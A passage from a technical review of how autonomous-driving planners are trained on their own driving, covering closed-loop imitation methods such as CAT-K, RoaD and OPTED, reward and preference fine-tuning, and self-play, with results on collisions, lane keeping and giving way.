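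In HUGSIM, a different simulator in which Lao Siji hadn't trained, WA-JEPA scores 0.461 and Lao Siji 0.460, so much of WA-JEPA's deficit in AlpaSim probably comes from not having trained there. DrivoR is behind in HUGSIM too, at 0.322. AutoVLA, WA-JEPA and DrivoR rank in the same order on NAVSIM and AlpaSim, so the open-loop score has some use for comparing planners with similar training.

Every planner without closed-loop training left the road or route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it had a front collision. Each scene ends at the first failure, so a car that runs off the road before a junction never meets the traffic there. The lower collision rate therefore doesn't show that these planners were good at avoiding other vehicles.

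### Better steering, no better at crossings

Gao and colleagues trained Lao Siji in five rounds. In each, the planner drove through the training scenes, and the team added the situations it reached to the data. If the car had drifted off course, a program with access to the map drew a path that would bring it back within 2 to 3 seconds. In other situations, the planner had no path to copy and was only penalised for planning to pass within 30 centimetres of a road edge or another road user. The penalty could push the path sideways but couldn't shorten it, and nothing else in these rounds taught the planner to slow down.

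The car left the road or route in 16 scenes, compared with 56 for openpilot after training on human recordings, but front collisions stayed at 15. The average score rose by 0.38 in right turns and 0.30 in left turns. It rose by only 0.06 in scenes with crossing traffic and 0.05 in starts from a stop line, and both increases are too small to rule out chance. In scenes with pedestrians near the car's path, front collisions stayed at five or six.

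The team removed parts of the training one at a time to find out which mattered. Removing the paths back to the lane lowered the score by 0.117. Removing the human recordings that the team had altered to start from a slightly wrong position lowered it by 0.063, and removing the planner's memory of earlier parts of the route lowered it by 0.042. Removing the sideways penalty made no measurable difference as long as the planner had paths to copy. Every version had between 12 and 18 front collisions.

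What prevents most front collisions is a rule outside the trained planner. Lao Siji's network proposes a path, and a separate layer sets the target speed:

$$v^*=\min(v_{\text{set}},\,v_{\text{curve}},\,v_{\text{lead}})$$

Here $v_{\text{set}}$ comes from the car's initial speed and the planned speed, and $v_{\text{curve}}$ limits the speed in bends. The lead limit, $v_{\text{lead}}$, comes from openpilot's existing controller for following another vehicle. When the team removed this limit, the number of scenes with front collisions rose from 15 to 76 and the score fell by 0.150. The team removed two other rules at the same time, but they account for at most a small part of the fall in score.

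The limit also accounts for Lao Siji's lead over py123d_garage. Without the limit, and with the same speed layer, the two scored 0.763 and 0.756, too close to separate. So the learned plan alone doesn't reliably keep a safe gap. The comparison may exaggerate this weakness, though, because removing the limit also takes the car to speeds it hadn't practised at.

More imitation training didn't help. When the team trained an earlier version for longer on human recordings, it had the lowest displacement error of its family but the largest increase in at-fault failures, though the change in its overall score could have been due to chance. Training directly on the human paths from the simulator's training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Gao and colleagues point out that once the planner is somewhere the human never was, the recording is from a different position and a different moment in the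 traffic. Most of these experiments used a single training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### Two seconds ahead of the human

Lao Siji had 44 at-fault front collisions over three training runs. Of the 10 in left turns, 9 were with crossing or oncoming traffic. Of the 12 at stops and in starts from a stop line, 8 were with crossing traffic, and of the 12 in right turns, 7 were with stationary vehicles.

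The team could compare the car's timing with the human driver's in 35 of the 44. The planner was ahead in 31, and the median lead was 2.0 seconds. At 8 metres per second, that is 16 metres. If the human had waited for a van to cross, a planner two seconds early could reach the junction while the van was still in it.

The timing suggests that the planner fails to give way, but doesn't prove it on its own. If the planner is also ahead of the human in nine out of ten scenes that end well, we should expect 31 out of 35. Imitation may not be the cause of the early arrivals. The program-drawn corrective paths had the car catch up when it lagged behind the human for no good reason, but never had it slow down, and the speed layer also discouraged slowing. Gao and colleagues say that both may have contributed, but they didn't test either separately, or test whether closed-loop training could teach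 the planner to brake.

Waiting can also lower a planner's score in the simulation. The team made the car stop exactly where the human had stopped, for exactly as long, and found no measurable improvement. If the car set off slightly late, the recorded vehicle behind drove into it. AlpaSim doesn't score traffic lights, so running a red light doesn't lower a planner's score unless the planner causes a collision or leaves the road or route.

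The scores are probably also somewhat optimistic, because Gao and colleagues used the same 433 scenes to choose their training method, speed rules and the version they submitted. The third-place result came from a private test, which is better evidence of the planner's overall ability but doesn't show how often it gave way.

Another entry in the challenge shows how much replayed traffic can distort a test of braking. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) added automatic braking to a planner that had caused collisions in 35 of 150 scenes. With braking, the planner got full marks in 9 of those 35 scenes but still caused a collision in another 9. In 11, the car avoided the original collision but a replayed vehicle hit it from behind.

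## Does it help to train a model on its own driving?

Lao Siji learned to steer back to its lane by practising in a simulator, but it had as many front collisions as before. Many other teams now train models on the models' own driving, and most still rely on imitation. In closed-loop imitation, a model learns to drive as a human would, but at least some of its training situations come from its own rollouts.

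*Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, the NVIDIA survey mentioned at the start, sorts training methods by who generates the actions, what generates the world's response, and what the objective is. In behaviour cloning, a human driver generates the actions, the recording supplies the response, and the objective is to match the human's next movement. Once the model generates the actions, the recording no longer shows what the cameras would see, so a simulator has to supply the response. The objective also becomes harder to define, because the human never drove from the places the model ends up.

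### Shifted copies of the recordings

The oldest approach trains a model to correct mistakes that its developers chose in advance, without using the model's own actions. Bojarski and colleagues did this with shifted camera views. In 2018, ChauffeurNet moved the car slightly off its recorded path and drew a path back for the network to copy.

Some token models use a similar technique, replacing the token closest to the recorded movement with a slightly wrong one so that the next step starts from a slightly wrong position. Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA tried two versions of this on SMART, the traffic model described earlier, and neither helped. The realism score fell from 0.7581 to about 0.756 after the extra training, and with larger errors it fell to 0.740 in one version and 0.731 in the other. The researchers think the random errors produced many situations that the model would never reach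 by itself, and too few that it would.

### The likely token nearest the human's path

An alternative is to let the model drive freely and train it to return to the recorded path. This scored much worse, between 0.636 and 0.648. At a junction where the human driver turned left, the model may reasonably go straight on. Training it to return to the recorded path then makes no sense, because that path is on another street. Deleting the rollouts that strayed too far from the recorded path raised the score only to 0.686.

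CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K", is a compromise between these two approaches. Write $s_t$ for a road user's state in the rollout, $f(s_t,c)$ for the state that token $c$ leads to, $\hat s_{t+1}$ for the next recorded state and $d$ for the distance between two states. At each step, CAT-K takes the model's $K$ most likely tokens and carries out the one that ends nearest the recording:

$$c_t=\arg\min_{c\,\in\,\text{top-}K} d\big(f(s_t,c),\hat s_{t+1}\big)$$

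The training target $\hat c_t$ comes from the same formula, but applied to the whole vocabulary. The model trains on these targets with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose the human turns left, and the model's two most likely tokens are "straight on" and "slightly left". With $K=2$, the car goes slightly left and ends up 40 centimetres outside the human's path. The target for that step is a sharper left turn, to which the model gave a low probability. The next step starts from the car's new position, and its target is the token that leads back to the human's path.

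With $K=1$ the model drives freely, and when $K$ equals the vocabulary size, CAT-K is the same as behaviour cloning. Zhang and colleagues used $K=32$ with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens.

On the 2024 leaderboard for simulated traffic, SMART scored 0.7591 with 7 million parameters and 0.7614 with 102 million. Zhang and colleagues raised the small model's score to 0.7671 with carefully tuned behaviour cloning alone, and adding CAT-K brought it to 0.7702. Much of the improvement therefore came from tuning, but the 0.0031 from CAT-K is still more than the 0.0023 gained by making the model 14 times larger.

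They also tested the method on an ego planner that outputs continuous movements, in about 880 scenes.

| Extra training | Collisions | Off the road | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68% | 0.53% | 1.36 m |
| More behaviour cloning | 5.99% | 0.58% | 1.35 m |
| Free driving, always the most likely movement | 4.33% | 1.38% | 1.18 m |
| CAT-K with K = 3 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 1.31 m |

CAT-K reduced collisions by 25.7% and departures from the road by 33.9%. If each scene counts once, collisions fell from about 50 scenes to 37, but departures fell only from about five to three, which could be chance. Free driving prevented almost as many collisions as CAT-K, so most of that benefit in this test came from practising on the model's own mistakes, not from staying near the human. But the freely trained planner left the road more than twice as often as the original, even though it had the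 lowest displacement error. Zhang and colleagues explain that it had learned to aim for an average of several possible paths, which may not be on a road even when each path is good.

### From tokens to cameras

CAT-K is hard to apply to a planner that works from camera images. Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoaD* that such a planner often outputs a whole trajectory, which a separate controller then follows imperfectly. CAT-K then has no list of tokens in which to find the one that leads back to the recording. These planners also tend to propose similar paths, so there may be none close to the human driver's. CAT-K also requires rendering camera images again after every training update, which takes too much compute.

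RoaD, short for "rollouts as demonstrations", therefore trains the planner to copy its own most human-like driving. The planner samples several trajectories, and the simulated car follows the one closest to the human's recorded trajectory. The chosen trajectory then becomes the example to copy. If all the samples are too far from the recording, the method blends the planner's trajectory into the human's and uses the result.

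In simulated traffic, this method did about as well as CAT-K, scoring 0.7847 on the leaderboard against CAT-K's 0.7846. Replacing the rollouts with new ones made little difference. On a smaller set of scenes, the score rose from 0.7653 to 0.7664 when the team collected rollouts once, and to 0.7673 when they kept replacing them. For a camera planner in AlpaSim, Garcia-Cobo and colleagues report a 41% higher driving score and 54% fewer collisions in scenes the planner had not trained on.

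### A teacher that needs no camera

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaces the recording with a teacher that can drive from any position. The teacher receives an exact map and the positions of all road users, and it learns by trial and error in a fast simulator without images. It is rewarded for progress along the route the human took and penalised for collisions and leaving the road.

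The student is a camera planner already trained on human driving. It drives through AlpaSim, and at each state it reaches, OPTED places the teacher at the same point in the fast simulator and lets it drive for a few seconds. The student then trains to output the teacher's path. This is the DAgger procedure with a program as the expert. OPTED only loosely fits the definition of closed-loop imitation, because human driving influences the student's earlier training and the teacher's route, but the path the student copies is the teacher's.

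Da Col and colleagues tested two student models on 441 scenes. LTFv6 comes from the LEAD project and receives the car's speed and acceleration along with images. VaVAM is built on a video model and receives images from one camera but not the car's speed. They scored both models with the metric used for Lao Siji, here out of 100.

| | LTFv6: score | At-fault collisions | Displacement error | VaVAM: score | At-fault collisions | Displacement error |
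|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 26.5 | 10.2% | 4.34 m | 3.9 | 18.6% | 6.78 m |
| Trained further on recordings | 12.8 | 26.0% | 0.60 m | 25.2 | 12.8% | 4.43 m |
| Trained with RoaD's blended paths | 32.9 | 17.1% | 0.75 m | 30.7 | 11.0% | 4.92 m |
| Trained with OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 1.67 m | 37.1 | 13.5% | 6.20 m |

Further training on recordings reduced LTFv6's displacement error by 86%, yet its driving score fell by half. The model may have driven worse because it learned to extrapolate its own speed and acceleration, as the copycat models did, but the team didn't test this.

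OPTED raised VaVAM's score more than ninefold, from 3.9 to 37.1, but most of that increase came from adapting to the simulator. Training on recordings rendered in AlpaSim had already raised the score to 25.2 before the teacher was used. At high speed, VaVAM tended to plan paths too slow for the car's current motion, and the controller turned the implied braking into swerves. Limiting the combined braking and sideways force raised the score from 37.1 to 50.6 without any more training, which was about as much as the teacher had added.

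The comparison with RoaD is also incomplete. Both students output a single path, so Da Col and colleagues could use RoaD's blending step but not its choice among several samples. Their method is limited by its teacher, which scored 64.8 when driving in AlpaSim through the same controller.

In a separate experiment without cameras, the teachers that drove best produced worse students. Two teachers with a memory of past steps scored above 97, compared with 93.3 for the teacher that Da Col and colleagues chose. But students of the chosen teacher drove 2.86 kilometres per collision or departure from the road, compared with 1.75 and 2.08 for students of the other two. A teacher that relies on memory has none to use when the method starts it partway through another driver's drive. A student that sees only the present moment also can't reproduce decisions based on the past. LEAD's original expert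 caused a similar problem by reacting to things that its learner couldn't see.

The teacher does greatly reduce the number of practice drives needed. In the same experiment, a student needed about 6,800 drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score, while learning directly from rewards took 6.2 million. If the model drove from camera images, a simulator would have to render every one of those drives.

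### When the recording is the wrong answer

Suppose a human driver passed a crossing one second before a pedestrian stepped onto it. In the rollout, the model's car reaches the crossing two seconds later than the human did, when the pedestrian is in the road. The recorded path still leads straight over the crossing, so a model trained to return to that path would learn to drive at the pedestrian.

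Even without a pedestrian, returning to the recorded position can require odd driving. If the human drove at 10 metres per second and the model's car is 2 metres behind, it has to cover 7 metres in the next half second to catch up, an average of 14 metres per second.

CAT-K and RoaD reduce the problem by keeping the car near the recording, so it seldom falls two seconds behind, but the model gets little practice at recovering from large errors. For Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues gave the planner no path to copy in some situations and only penalised bad plans. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses an expert program in the CARLA simulator and checks the expert's solutions by simulating them before the planner learns from them. The expert assumes other road users won't respond to the car over the next few moments, so its solutions can also be wrong when they do respond. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) adds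 that some states a model reaches are much harder to recover from than others, and that the corrections can be unreliable.

Da Col and colleagues argue that targets taken from recordings become increasingly biased as the car moves away from them, and that RoaD's blended paths are often unsafe. OPTED's higher scores support their argument. But both students had fewer at-fault collisions with the blended paths than with OPTED. This may be because the collision figures don't account for how far each car got before it failed. It may also be an effect of log replay. The human driver got through the recorded traffic without a crash, so a car that keeps to the human's timing will usually fit through the same gaps.

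### Rectifying and regretting

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, keep the recording as the target even after the car has drifted, and examine how the model learns from it. Their model predicts the next six seconds for one vehicle, moves it along the first part of that path, and predicts again from the new state. The error of the later prediction, $L_1$, depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ directly and also through the state $s_1$ that the earlier prediction led to:

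$$\frac{dL_1}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{ds_1}{d\theta}$$

The first term improves the prediction from wherever the car now is. The second changes the earlier prediction so that the car ends up somewhere easier to predict from, which Yadav and colleagues call "regretting" a mistake instead of rectifying it. The recorded future that $L_1$ is based on wasn't available to the model when it made the earlier prediction. A simulator that passes gradients back through time uses both terms, and Yadav and colleagues propose dropping the second.

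They trained both versions on nuScenes with a new prediction every 1.5 seconds, then varied the interval in the test. The table gives the percentage of six-second rollouts with a collision.

| Seconds between predictions in the test | 6 (one plan) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 2.98 | 2.72 | 2.61 | 2.20 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| First term only | 3.02 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.89 |

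The model trained with both terms did best at the interval it had trained with and much worse when it had to predict more often. The same thing happened with training intervals of 2 and 3 seconds. A model that had learned to arrange convenient states at fixed times would behave this way, but a model could also become too specialised to one interval for other reasons. It is also usually right for a driver to consider where an action will lead. Yadav and colleagues accept that passing gradients through time is generally sound, but they object to combining it with a recorded future as the target.

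Without the second term, closed-loop training clearly beat training on recordings alone when the model predicted every half second. Collisions fell by 22% on nuScenes, 35% on DeepScenario (a dataset of busy junctions) and 17% on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, the two models' collision rates were the same for the first 1.5 seconds and then diverged. When the model made a single six-second plan instead, there was no clear difference between the two training methods. So the extra training slowed the growth of the model's errors rather than making it a better forecaster.

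Training the model on its own driving also made the car jerk less, although the catch-up example would suggest that returning to the recording makes it jerk more. Sudden changes in acceleration exceeded the comfort limit in 0.10% of cases, compared with 0.44% for the model trained on recordings alone. The team attributes this to the car drifting less, so it needs only gentle corrections.

### Staying in lane or dealing with others?

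The clearest gains are in steering. In comma.ai's experiment, described earlier, only the models trained in simulators reliably returned to their lane. The company uses this kind of training for its driver-assistance product, so the method works outside the laboratory. But a person supervises that system, and the experiment did not test whether the models would give way.

OPTED shows the same pattern in a full driving test. LTFv6 left the road in nearly half as many scenes as before, but its at-fault collisions rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. Da Col and colleagues point out that these collision figures don't account for how far the car drove, and say the distance between collisions was about the same as before. If so, LTFv6 learned from its teacher to stay on the road but got no better at avoiding other vehicles, even though the teacher's rewards penalised collisions.

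In Yadav and colleagues' half-second test on DeepScenario, departures from the road fell by 61%, from 22.3% to 8.6%, while collisions fell by 35%. On nuScenes, departures fell by 67% and collisions by 22%. On Argoverse 2, departures fell by only 10% and collisions by 17%. Its recordings have five times as many points per second, which may have kept the ordinary model from drifting as far.

The results for simulated traffic are less clear. Compared with a SMART model that was just trained for longer on recordings, CAT-K raised the speed and acceleration part of the realism score by 0.0069, the map part by 0.0020 and the interaction part by 0.0009. RoaD raised the interaction part by 0.0026 and left the map part unchanged, but Garcia-Cobo and colleagues compared RoaD with the original model, not one trained for longer. In Zhang and colleagues' test, just training for longer on recordings raised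 the interaction part by 0.0020. When Wang and colleagues counted collisions directly, as described earlier, CAT-K had slightly more than SMART.

Better lane keeping can also reduce collisions, because a car that drifts across the centre line may hit an oncoming vehicle. Fewer collisions therefore don't always mean that the car behaves better towards others. The 54% reduction that Garcia-Cobo and colleagues report could include many crashes prevented by better lane keeping. To find out, one would have to sort the collisions by cause, as Gao and colleagues did for Lao Siji.

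### Practising with traffic that responds

Most of these methods train in log replay, where other road users don't slow down to let the self-driving car in or brake when it cuts across them. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) instead used a second network to move about half of the other road users during training. This network took the self-driving car's position into account and gave each road user it moved a goal, which was a place that road user had reached in the recording. The rest repeated their recorded movements.

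They report up to 27.0% fewer collisions on nuScenes and 79.5% fewer at one DeepScenario junction than with training on recordings alone. Both figures are for a model that makes a new prediction every second. The table again gives the percentage of six-second rollouts with a collision.

| Seconds between predictions | 6 (one plan) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, recordings only | 2.98 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 3.95 |
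| nuScenes, closed-loop training | 2.91 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 3.10 |
| Junction, recordings only | 1.43 | 3.19 | 10.13 | 14.04 |
| Junction, closed-loop training | 1.31 | 1.33 | 2.08 | 5.81 |

At the junction, the model trained on recordings crashed seven times as often when it made a new prediction every second as when it made one plan and kept to it. Closed-loop training removed most of that increase, but the resulting collision rate of 2.08% was still higher than the 1.43% that the model trained on recordings achieved with a single plan. The 79.5% reduction therefore measures how much of the damage from frequent predictions the training prevented, and is little evidence that the car became better at dealing with other people. The nuScenes result is a more genuine improvement, because collisions fall by about a fifth, from 2.49% to 2.00%, even when each model uses its best prediction interval.

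The reactive traffic accounts for only part of the improvement. A model trained entirely in log replay had a collision rate of 2.24% on nuScenes with a prediction every second. That is about two thirds of the way down from 2.74% to 2.00%, and the remaining difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

Yadav and Meisen nevertheless concluded that reactive training is essential for learning to negotiate, because a model trained only with simulated road users had over 23% fewer collisions in the first second than one trained in log replay. A later version of *Rectify, Don't Regret* gives matching collision rates for such training but interprets them very differently. It reports that the goals dominated the simulated road users' behaviour, so they closely repeated their recorded movements and were "effectively non-reactive". A model could hardly have learned to negotiate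 with them. Both papers' tests also used log replay, where a cyclist never slows down for the car, however early the car signals that it intends to go first.

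## Can rewards and preferences teach what imitation misses?

In closed-loop imitation, the model trains on situations that its own mistakes lead to, but its target is still a path that a person drove or a teacher chose, so a collision is penalised only because it takes the car away from that path. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in a simulator and receives a score, called a reward, for what happens. Engineers can penalise a collision directly, even in a situation that no driver in the data faced. Preference learning is a milder change, in which the model learns from pairs of outcomes labelled to show which is better.

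### A penalty for coming too close

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, kept imitation and added a simple safety reward. Their planner maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the planner gives to the human's action. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. In familiar situations both terms guide the planner. In situations that the recordings don't cover, the reward does most of the work.

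The reward has two parts. With $d$ for the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle and $e$ for the distance past the road edge (negative while the car is on the road),

$$R=\min(d-1,\,0)+\mathrm{clip}(-1-e,\,-2,\,0)$$

where "clip" keeps the value between −2 and 0. A car that passes 40 centimetres from another vehicle gets −0.6, and one that stays more than a metre from everything gets 0.

The team, mostly from Waymo, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. They sorted the test scenes by difficulty, using a classifier that estimated how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in each segment. On the hardest 1%, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone. The reported improvement over reinforcement learning alone was 40%.

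Imitation did well in easy scenes and much worse in hard ones. Across the difficulty levels, the standard deviation of the failure rate was 1.29 for behaviour cloning, 0.78 for a closed-loop imitation method and 0.37 for the method that combined imitation with a reward. Behaviour cloning also did worse when the team trained it only on the hardest 1% of segments, while the combined method still performed well. The reward seems to have supplied information that 40,000 difficult examples did not.

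The reward provides little information about giving way. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 1.5 metres behind another, has a time gap of 0.075 seconds and receives no penalty. A car parked on an empty road also gets the maximum reward of 0, so only the imitation term trains the planner to drive. Lu and colleagues deliberately left this to imitation because they consider a complete reward for good driving an open problem. Their planner trained on the reward alone swerved more and accelerated abruptly.

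The tests used log replay, and the failure rate combines collisions with leaving the road, so we can't tell how much of the 38% comes from better steering and how much from better behaviour towards others.

### Ranking the model's own futures

Tian and Goel start from a small version of MotionLM with one million parameters. The model generates 64 rollouts for each training scene, and software ranks them by how closely they resemble the recording, as a substitute for human preference. The ranking compares five weighted features at every step: whether a road user is in a collision (weight 10), its distance from the road edge (5), its clearance from others (2), how hard it steers or brakes (1), and its speed (1).

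The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If $\phi_t^i$ holds the features of road user $i$ at step $t$ of the rollout and $\tilde\phi_{t'}^i$ those at step $t'$ of the recording, the distance is

$$d=\sum_i\min_{\mu}\sum_{t,t'}\mu_{t,t'}^i\,\lVert\phi_t^i-\tilde\phi_{t'}^i\rVert$$

Here $\mu_{t,t'}^i$ is the share of step $t$ that the method matches with step $t'$, and the method must use every step equally. A simulated car whose actions match the human's but are offset by half a second can therefore still have a small distance, although its displacement error may be several metres.

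This tolerance makes it harder to judge who gave way. If a driver waits two seconds for a cyclist and then drives for two, the speeds might be 0, 0, 8 and 8 metres per second. A simulated car that drives first and then waits has speeds of 8, 8, 0 and 0, which the method can score as a perfect match. Only the collision and clearance features might show that the car cut in front of the cyclist.

The 16 closest rollouts become preferred examples and the 16 farthest become unpreferred ones, which makes 16 pairs per scene. For a pair $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$, the training loss is

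$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(\xi^+)}}{e^{s(\xi^+)}+e^{s(\xi^-)}},\qquad s(\xi)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid a_{<t},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid a_{<t},c)}$$

where $c$ is the scene, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The score $s$ measures how much more probable the rollout has become since training on pairs began. At the start both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred score to 1 and lowers the other to −1, the loss falls to 0.13.

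Unlike the recordings, the pairs contain the model's own bad rollouts, so training can make those rollouts less likely. The table compares this method with four alternatives.

| Further training | Interaction part | Map part | Realism score | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.721 | 1.398 m |
| Pairs ranked by displacement error | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.714 | 1.379 m |
| Imitating the rollouts ranked best by transport distance | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.723 | 1.428 m |
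| Recording preferred to every rollout | – | – | 0.720 | 1.539 m |
| Pairs ranked by transport distance | 0.786 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 1.413 m |

Ranking by displacement error improved the model's forecasts but made its simulations less realistic, while ranking by transport distance made the simulations more realistic and the forecasts worse. Most of the gain in realism came from the map component of the score, and the interaction component rose by only 0.008, so the model learned more about roads than about other road users, as with closed-loop imitation.

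Imitating only the best rollouts helped little because it also made the bad ones more probable. Always preferring recordings to rollouts had a different flaw, because the classifier Tian and Goel trained to tell the two apart relied on how smooth the movements were. It gave a 0.88 probability that people would prefer a smooth simulation with cars stuck in the road, and 0.19 for a more human-like one with zigzag paths.

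The amount of preference data also matters. With only one preference pair for every two training scenes, the model became worse than before. It had moved away from the original model to fit an incomplete signal. With more pairs, it moved equally far and performed better, though moving too far still eventually reduced realism.

In a timing test, five volunteers took an average of 0.7 seconds to compare two simulations with one road user, but 42 seconds when there were 80. At that rate, Tian and Goel estimate that one person would have needed 633 days to rank their training data. Their automatic ranking avoids this work, but they measured its success with the realism score, which uses features similar to the ranking's. They did not ask people which traffic they preferred.

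### Rewarding realism

Two newer methods use the realism score itself as the reward. SMART-R1, from Pei and colleagues, lets the SMART traffic model finish a simulation, calculates its score $r$ and subtracts a fixed threshold:

$$A=r-0.77$$

Training makes the movements in that simulation more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. A penalty limits how much the model can change from its earlier version. Before and after this stage, the model trains with CAT-K, the closed-loop imitation method from the previous section, so that its driving stays close to how people drive.

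In tests on 2% of the validation scenes, the reward stage raised the score slightly, from 0.7734 to 0.7740. The gain was sensitive to the threshold, with the score at 0.7735 for a threshold of 0.76 and 0.7727 for 0.78. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms reduced the score to between 0.761 and 0.770. The final round of imitation raised the best version's score to 0.7746.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, address a weakness of this reward. The realism score describes a whole group of rollouts, so it doesn't show which of them were good. They calculate the score again with each rollout left out. If $M_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$, its reward is

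$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{-j}-M_{-i}$$

Suppose a group of four rollouts scores 0.76 without the first rollout and 0.78 without any one of the others. Subtracting each score from their average, 0.775, gives the first rollout +0.015 and each of the others −0.005. The first might get more credit because it is the only one in which a car yields, as the recorded driver did.

Collisions changed by very different amounts in these methods' own measurements. As the earlier table shows, SMART-R1 barely raised the collision feature of the realism score, which isn't a crash rate. Imitation with CAT-K alone achieved more than half of that rise. Ahmadi and colleagues counted collisions directly for the recording car and up to eight selected road users in each of 8,800 scenes.

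| Reward for SMART | Realism score | Collisions | Off the road | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 1.30 m |
| Contribution to the realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 1.31 m |
| Penalties for collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 1.36 m |
| The same penalties plus displacement error | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 1.32 m |

The realism reward prevented a fifth of collisions, almost exactly as many as penalising them directly. This is plausible because the recorded road users hardly ever collide, and the collision feature carries a quarter of the weight. Direct penalties kept more vehicles on the road but lowered the realism score on the full validation set from 0.7804 to 0.7786.

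Fewer collisions might justify a loss of realism in a planner, but the realism reward looks better for simulated traffic because it achieved nearly the same safety without that loss. Ahmadi and colleagues show a scene in which the original model drives into a pedestrian while entering a roundabout, and the retrained model avoids her. They don't report how often road users yield across all scenes, and they acknowledge that the realism score is only a proxy.

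### Learning to drive among copies

In self-play, copies of one model control many cars, each with its own destination, and learn from rewards by trial and error, without needing human driving examples. As the model improves, the other cars drive better too. Crashes and near misses that are rare in recordings are common early in training, and the cars respond to each other, unlike those in log replay.

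The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues described in 2025. Its cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). At 50 kilometres per hour, that distance would take nearly seven years of continuous driving.

That figure comes from a test in which the surrounding traffic was also trained by self-play. It shows that the cars could coordinate with each other, but not that they could drive as safely among people. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that GIGAFLOW used only synthetic maps and gave all its vehicles the same dynamics. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an attempt to reproduce the approach in another simulator, as a step towards driving in Tartu, Estonia. The attempt didn't reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

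GIGAFLOW's model receives exact positions, whereas many real planners work from camera images. To train a camera planner, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026) first trained a small teacher for 25 billion steps by a method similar to GIGAFLOW's. The teacher then labelled the situations that its student, the camera planner, reached in a simulator with very simple graphics, where vehicles look like boxes. This follows DAgger, except that the student drove every car in the scene. Finally, the team adapted the student's image network to real photographs and left its planning network unchanged.

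One version of the planner DrivoR was trained by self-play and another on human recordings. In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders reconstructed real streets, the self-play version scored 38.5 out of 100 and the imitation version 35.7. For a simpler DrivoR that outputs only one path, the self-play version scored 33.2 and the imitation version 20.7.

Most of the benefit for the simpler planner came from training on its own driving. It scored 18.6 when it learned from the teacher's recorded drives and 30.1 when it drove one car while the teacher labelled its mistakes. Letting it drive all the cars added a final 3.1 points, which may have come from the extra training data those cars supplied rather than from richer interactions.

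*DriveZero*, a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, uses another teacher that starts from random behaviour. *DriveZero* (2026) describes training it in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, with the reward

$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\left(g_t+\frac1{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is a penalty for serious events such as collisions, $d_t$ is 1 if such an event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and $g_t$ is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ measure safety, compliance and comfort from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies them, a car can't make up for a score of 0 in one by doing well in the others. Even six scores of 0.9 give a product of only 0.53.

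The teacher averaged 93.57 on nuPlan's closed-loop tests, and a camera planner that learned from it scored 46.6 in HUGSIM. On NAVSIM, the camera planner scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human driver. The higher score doesn't show that it drives more safely than the human, because part of the planner learned to predict the kind of score NAVSIM uses, and NAVSIM tests only four seconds at a time in traffic that doesn't respond to the planner.

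The system also depends on human driving. Its scenes come from real recordings, and its training goals are places the human driver later reached. By default the teacher controls only one car, while the other vehicles mostly follow a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. Self-play made little difference on nuPlan, which *DriveZero* attributes to nuPlan's traffic following the Intelligent Driver Model too. Xiaomi's team still chose the self-play version for real roads because they expect it to expose the model to more natural interactions.

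### What the reward leaves out

A model trained on a reward will exploit whatever the reward omits. Tian and Goel saw this when they ranked rollouts by one feature at a time. Ranking by progress alone lowered the realism score from 0.721 to 0.710, and ranking by comfort alone lowered it to 0.705, partly because collisions increased. A car can score well on comfort without braking to avoid a collision. CRAFT, the reweighting method for simulated traffic, also caused more collisions when its evaluator's scores carried too much weight.

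Adding criteria helps, and all five features together worked best in that test. Keeping the model close to human driving also limits how far it can exploit a gap in the reward. But none of the rewards whose formulas or features are given above includes who had right of way. A car that goes when it is another driver's turn loses no reward if it keeps its distance and the other driver brakes smoothly.

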